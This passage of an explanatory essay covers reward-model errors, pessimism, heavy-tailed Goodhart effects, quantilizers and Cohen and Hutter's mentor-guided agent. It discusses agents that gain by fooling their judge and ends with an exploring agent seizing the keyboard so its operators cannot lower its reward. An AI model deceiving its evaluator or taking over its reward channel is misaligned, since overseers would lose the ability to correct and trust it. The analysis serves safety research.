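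Armstrong replies that this holds only if value rises and falls roughly in proportion to resources. If losing all of any one essential thing is disastrous, an optimizer will avoid giving up all of it. Another reader of the post argues that the candidate measures often share a cause. In the chatbot example, accuracy raises both the customers' ratings and the experts' scores, while flattery raises only the ratings.

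Pessimism does better than averaging in Demski's case, because the bad option's lowest score is 0 and the good option's is 5.9, whatever the weights. But it works only if the true goal is among the candidates, an assumption called realizability. Armstrong would guarantee this by defining the true goal as the output of a fixed procedure for combining people's preferences. Demski doubts that people have a goal that exact. Adding more candidates makes it more likely that the true goal is included, but a single absurd goal that scores the good option at 0 would make the two options look equally bad.

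### An ensemble that agrees

Even if the judge measures the right thing, five reward models can all score an answer at 9 when it is worth 2. Disagreement between the models can't reveal an error they all share, and Eisenstein and colleagues found such errors in real reward models.

A judge could learn from its record. If options it rated 9 repeatedly turned out to be worth 2, it would lower such estimates. Demski calls a judge calibrated if nobody can improve its estimates by systematically raising or lowering them. Bayesian updating doesn't guarantee calibration when the true hypothesis isn't among those considered, so Demski withdrew his earlier claim that Bayes' rule defeats the form of Goodhart's law that corresponds to the optimizer's curse.

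Calibration is also of little use for extreme scores. If the judge has never scored an answer above 9 and the actor finds one that scores 12, there is no record of similar scores to correct it with. *AISC team report* (2023) points out that the best-looking actions usually lie far from the data, so estimates of their value depend heavily on prior beliefs about the judge's reliability.

Cohen and Hutter's idealized agent starts with a very large set of world models, rather than relying on disagreement that happens to arise in training. Each model predicts observations and rewards, and the agent updates the models' probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then takes the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, and chooses the plan whose worst expected reward among those models is highest.

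Suppose four models have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. With β = 0.95, the agent considers the first three. If they predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for a new plan and 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 for a familiar one, the agent picks the familiar plan because its lowest predicted reward is higher (0.4 versus 0.1). With β = 0.5, the agent would consider only the first model and pick the new plan.

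The set is so large that it contains a gloomy twin of the true model for every event of a certain complexity. The twin makes the same predictions as the true model until that event happens, and then predicts a reward of zero forever. No observation can count against the twin before the event, so its probability stays a fixed fraction *c* of the true model's. If β is close enough to 1, the agent always takes the twin into account and doesn't cause the event. The probability that it is ever the first to do so is at most

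$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where *w* is the initial probability of the true model. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it.

The bound can require extreme pessimism. If *w* is 0.01 and *c* is 0.001, 1 − β must be at most one in ten million to keep the risk below 1 percent. Cohen and Hutter note that a long period of safe experience beforehand can raise *w*, and with *w* at 0.5 the limit would be one in 200,000. The agent also needs the true model in its set, and its choices are computable only for very simple sets of models. The proof shows that the second premise can hold in principle, but it gives no reason to think that five neural networks with different random seeds satisfy it.

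### What happens when an actor searches for a high score

An uncertainty estimate can be right on average and still fail at the option an actor chooses. Suppose every option is worth 0, and two judges estimate each one with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The pessimistic score is the lower of the two estimates. This table gives the average results for the option with the highest pessimistic score:

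| Options searched | Pessimistic score | Gap between the two estimates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.56 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 1.97 | 0.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.17 | 0.27 |

For a random option, the lower of the two judges' estimates is safely below the true value. For the option that scores best out of a thousand, the lower estimate is almost 2 too high, even though the judges disagree about that option only a third as much as usual. The search has found an option that both judges happen to overrate. Their errors are already independent, so training them on separate data wouldn't help.

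A penalty based on the amount of data doesn't have this weakness. In the example of fifty unfamiliar actions, the penalty of 3/√*n* depended only on how often the dataset contained an action, so a lucky result couldn't make it smaller. But for images or text, measuring how far an option is from the data usually takes another trained model. An actor that follows the pathwise gradient of the pessimistic score also follows the slope of the uncertainty estimate, including its errors.

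Some AI safety researchers conclude that nobody should build an agent whose aim is to find whatever a judge scores highest. Such an agent gains by fooling the judge, even when the judge scores pessimistically. They compare a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother's opinion of how hard he works. Only the second has a reason to deceive her. On this view, adding judges or making them smarter doesn't remove the conflict between agent and judge, so designers should instead train agents to value the outcome itself.

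The objection doesn't apply to every use of a judge. Someone who thinks of five plans and picks the one that seems best is using a judge, but isn't searching for the plan that would impress them most. People who raise the objection also accept using scores as rewards in training, as long as the trained agent doesn't pursue the scores.

Defenders of judges reply that errors in the training rewards cause similar trouble. If the trainer mistakenly rewards an agent for holding a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, the agent may come to value pictures of diamonds. They add that a judge could examine the reasoning behind a plan as well as the plan itself, and reject plans that would make the agent too clever for the judge. They also point out that maximizing a judge's score can be perfectly safe, as when the judge gives 1 to a single approved plan and 0 to everything else. The critics answer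 that such a judge works only for plans that people could have written themselves.

Both sides argue mostly from thought experiments. The experiments with critics support the worry about searching but not the proposed fix, because a DDPG actor drifted toward overrated actions even though it had no aim beyond what training gave it. How widely the actor searches seems to matter more than what it values. The pessimistic score in the table rose to 0.67 with ten options to choose from and to 3.17 with a million.

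### Errors with heavy tails

A larger penalty can make up for a wider search, but how much larger it must be depends on how common extreme errors are. An error has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding a value *x* eventually falls more slowly than any decaying exponential function of *x*. The next table shows the penalty that would cover every error in the search with 95 percent probability, both for normal errors with a standard deviation of 1 and for heavy-tailed errors that exceed *x* with probability 1/*x*³ for any *x* above 1.

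| Options searched | Normal errors | Heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.9 | 27 |
| 1,000,000 | 5.3 | 269 |

Searching a thousand times as many options requires a penalty about a third larger if errors are normal, but ten times larger with these heavy-tailed errors. A designer who assumed normal errors would therefore set the penalty far too low.

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studied the same problem for a crude form of pessimism, the KL penalty on language models. It proved that if the original model's rewards are heavy-tailed, policies can earn arbitrarily high average reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the original model.

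Their proof takes all the answers that score above some threshold *t* and raises their total probability to *c*/*t*. Those answers score at least *t* each, so they add about *c* or more to the average reward. If *F̄*(*t*) is their original probability, the divergence is approximately

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{c}{t\,\bar F(t)}$$

With *c* = 10, the divergence for three reward distributions is:

| Chance of a reward above *t* | *t* = 1,000 | *t* = 1,000,000 |
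|---|---|---|
| Heavy tail, 1/*t*³ | 0.16 | 0.0003 |
| Exponential, *e*^(−*t*) | 10 | 10 |
| Normal | 5,000 | 5 million |

Gao and colleagues calculated that choosing the best of 60,000 answers gives a divergence of 10. With the heavy tail, the policy gets its extra reward with almost no divergence, by giving a very rare answer with an enormous score slightly more often. If the scores are enormous because of errors and true quality has a light tail, the answers are hardly better on average than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

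The theorem proves that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. In the example, the original model gives an answer that scores above 1,000 about once in a billion tries, so if a method learns from sampled answers, its samples would probably never include one. A method that follows the judge's gradient might reach such a policy faster.

Selecting answers by score can fail in the same way. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the judge's error is independent and has the same distribution, true quality averages half the score, as in the earlier calculation for reward models. If the error instead follows Student's *t*-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a standard heavy-tailed distribution, answers that score 10 have an average true quality of only about 0.4, and answers that score 100 only about 0.04, because such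 a high score is almost certainly due to error. Kwa and colleagues proved that under such conditions, the expected quality of answers scoring above a threshold returns to the average for all answers as the threshold rises.

When errors have light tails and are independent of true quality, the results are reassuring. Kwa and colleagues proved that relaxing the KL penalty then raises the expected true quality without limit, provided true quality has no upper bound. Independence matters as much as the tail does. In one of their examples, quality is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero for very good and very bad answers, but has a standard deviation of 2 for answers of quality between −1 and 1. The error averages zero at every level of quality. Yet among answers that score above 5, mediocre ones with lucky errors outnumber truly excellent ones by about 19,000 to 1, and their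 average quality is only 0.36. (Kwa and colleagues state that this average tends to 0 as the threshold rises. It actually tends to 1, since a high score is easiest to reach from the top of the mediocre range, but either way it stops rising.)

A lower confidence bound could do better than a KL penalty here, as long as the judge's uncertainty estimates show which answers it scores unreliably. Subtracting three standard deviations from each score would lower the mediocre answers' scores by 6 and leave the excellent answers' scores unchanged.

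Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. One, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by the language model Llama 7B-chat, and the scores looked approximately normal. The distribution of its scores for random strings of tokens was ambiguous. They then used a gradient-guided search to find the highest-scoring text they could. A policy that produced this text 1 percent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward, so it would be a very poor way to exploit the reward model.

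This is moderately good evidence that these reward models have light tails, but the tests measured scores rather than errors, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible texts. Gao and colleagues nevertheless saw true reward fall in their experiments. Kwa and colleagues think this probably happened because the errors depend on quality, so answers with large errors tend to be bad.

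Designers can also remove a heavy tail by capping the score, which limits how much any error can add. Kwa and colleagues warn that this creates a new problem when the true reward also has a heavy tail, as financial returns do. A capped reward would penalize a trading program no more for losing a billion dollars than for losing a million.

### Limiting the search

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed limiting how strongly the actor optimizes the scores, without changing the scores themselves. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that her quantilizer starts with a base distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, weighted by how likely they are. The quantilizer ranks these actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction *p*.

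A quantilizer with *p* = 0.1 can make any action at most ten times as likely as it was in the base distribution. For any cost that is never negative, it follows that

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{quantilizer}}[\text{cost}] \;\le\; \frac{1}{p}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}[\text{cost}]$$

If people cause a disaster once in a million decisions, the quantilizer causes one at most once in 100,000. The bound doesn't depend on the judge, so it holds even if the judge is misspecified, confidently wrong, or subject to heavy-tailed errors. In the heavy-tailed example, the harmful policy multiplied the probability of answers scoring above 1,000 by ten million, while a quantilizer with *p* = 0.01 could multiply it by at most 100. According to MIRI, no other method with the same protection against unknown costs achieves a higher expected score.

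The protection is only as good as the base distribution, and it weakens as the optimization gets stronger. To find a plan that people would think of once in a million decisions, *p* has to be about one in a million, and the bound then allows a million times the usual expected harm. The bound also covers only a single choice. Suppose a harmful scheme needs the same unusual move five days in a row, and people make that move 10 percent of the time. People would complete the scheme by chance once in 100,000 attempts, but a quantilizer with *p* = 0.1 that ranks the move highest every day would complete it every time. Choosing a whole five-day plan at once would restore the bound, but this requires a base distribution over five-day plans.

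Demski finds it appealing that a quantilizer can safely optimize harder when its designers are more certain of the goal. He takes this as a sign that representing uncertainty justifies only limited optimization. In practice, a writer at Forethought, a research organization, considers it an open problem how to train a quantilizer at all.

### Something to fall back on

A pessimistic actor needs at least one option that is both good and well understood, just as a quantilizer needs a base distribution that is safe on average. Without such an option, the actor's guarantee is very weak. If the most familiar option has an estimate of 6 and a penalty of 9, the actor's choice is guaranteed only to be worth at least −3. Doing nothing isn't always a safe alternative. An autopilot, for example, can't safely switch itself off in the air.

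Cohen and Hutter give their agent a mentor as a fallback, which may be a person or a trusted existing policy. Before each action, the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to their current probabilities, and calculates the value the mentor would achieve in that world. If this exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random positive amount, the mentor chooses the action. Suppose the mentor's value is 0.7, the agent's worst-case value is 0.4, and the random amount is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 2. The mentor then chooses the action with probability 0.3/2, or 15 percent. The mentor also chooses whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

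They proved that the agent's expected reward eventually becomes at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability that it asks the mentor falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between actions worth 1 and 0.5, and the agent learns to take the better one more than half the time.

These results assume that the true world and the mentor's actual policy are among the agent's models, and that real rewards stay above some positive minimum. They hold only in the limit, with no estimate of how long learning takes. The safety result covers events that the agent causes, so people must also trust the mentor not to cause a disaster.

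An agent that avoids every unprecedented event would also avoid good ones, such as the first use of a new drug. The mentor can take that step instead, and once the event has happened, the pessimistic prediction about it can be tested and refuted, but this leaves the riskiest discoveries to the mentor. Cohen and Hutter still expect a 99 percent pessimistic agent to outperform people, because people often overlook patterns that are at least 99 percent certain to be real. They offer no experiment, and they cite work by Gaskett (2003) in which extreme pessimism did more harm than good.

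### When new data would correct the error

If the actor's mistakes soon produce data that correct the judge, as with online critics and GAN discriminators, pessimism may have drawbacks and no benefit. Whether an agent should risk such a mistake depends on how much it would lose.

Suppose an agent earns 5 on each step and has 1,000 steps left. A new action has a 10 percent chance of earning 3 more per step; otherwise the agent loses *L* once and returns to its old action. On average, trying the new action gains about 0.1 × 3 × 1,000 = 300 and loses 0.9*L*, so it is worthwhile if *L* is below 333, even though the action will probably fail. If failure would end all future reward, *L* is about 5,000, and the agent should not try the action.

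Cohen and Hutter call situations that an agent can't escape "traps". They note that in a world that may contain traps, no agent can be guaranteed a small total loss compared with the best policy. They also cite their own proof that an agent certain to become optimal in every environment can't behave safely. Such an agent has to keep trying things to rule out every missed opportunity, and some of the things it tries may lead into traps.

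New data also have to reveal the error. More ratings from customers who like flattery would never correct the chatbot's judge. In the keyboard example, the agent could find out which theory is true by seizing the keyboard. An agent that explores might consider this worth trying once, and its operators might then be unable to enter a lower number.
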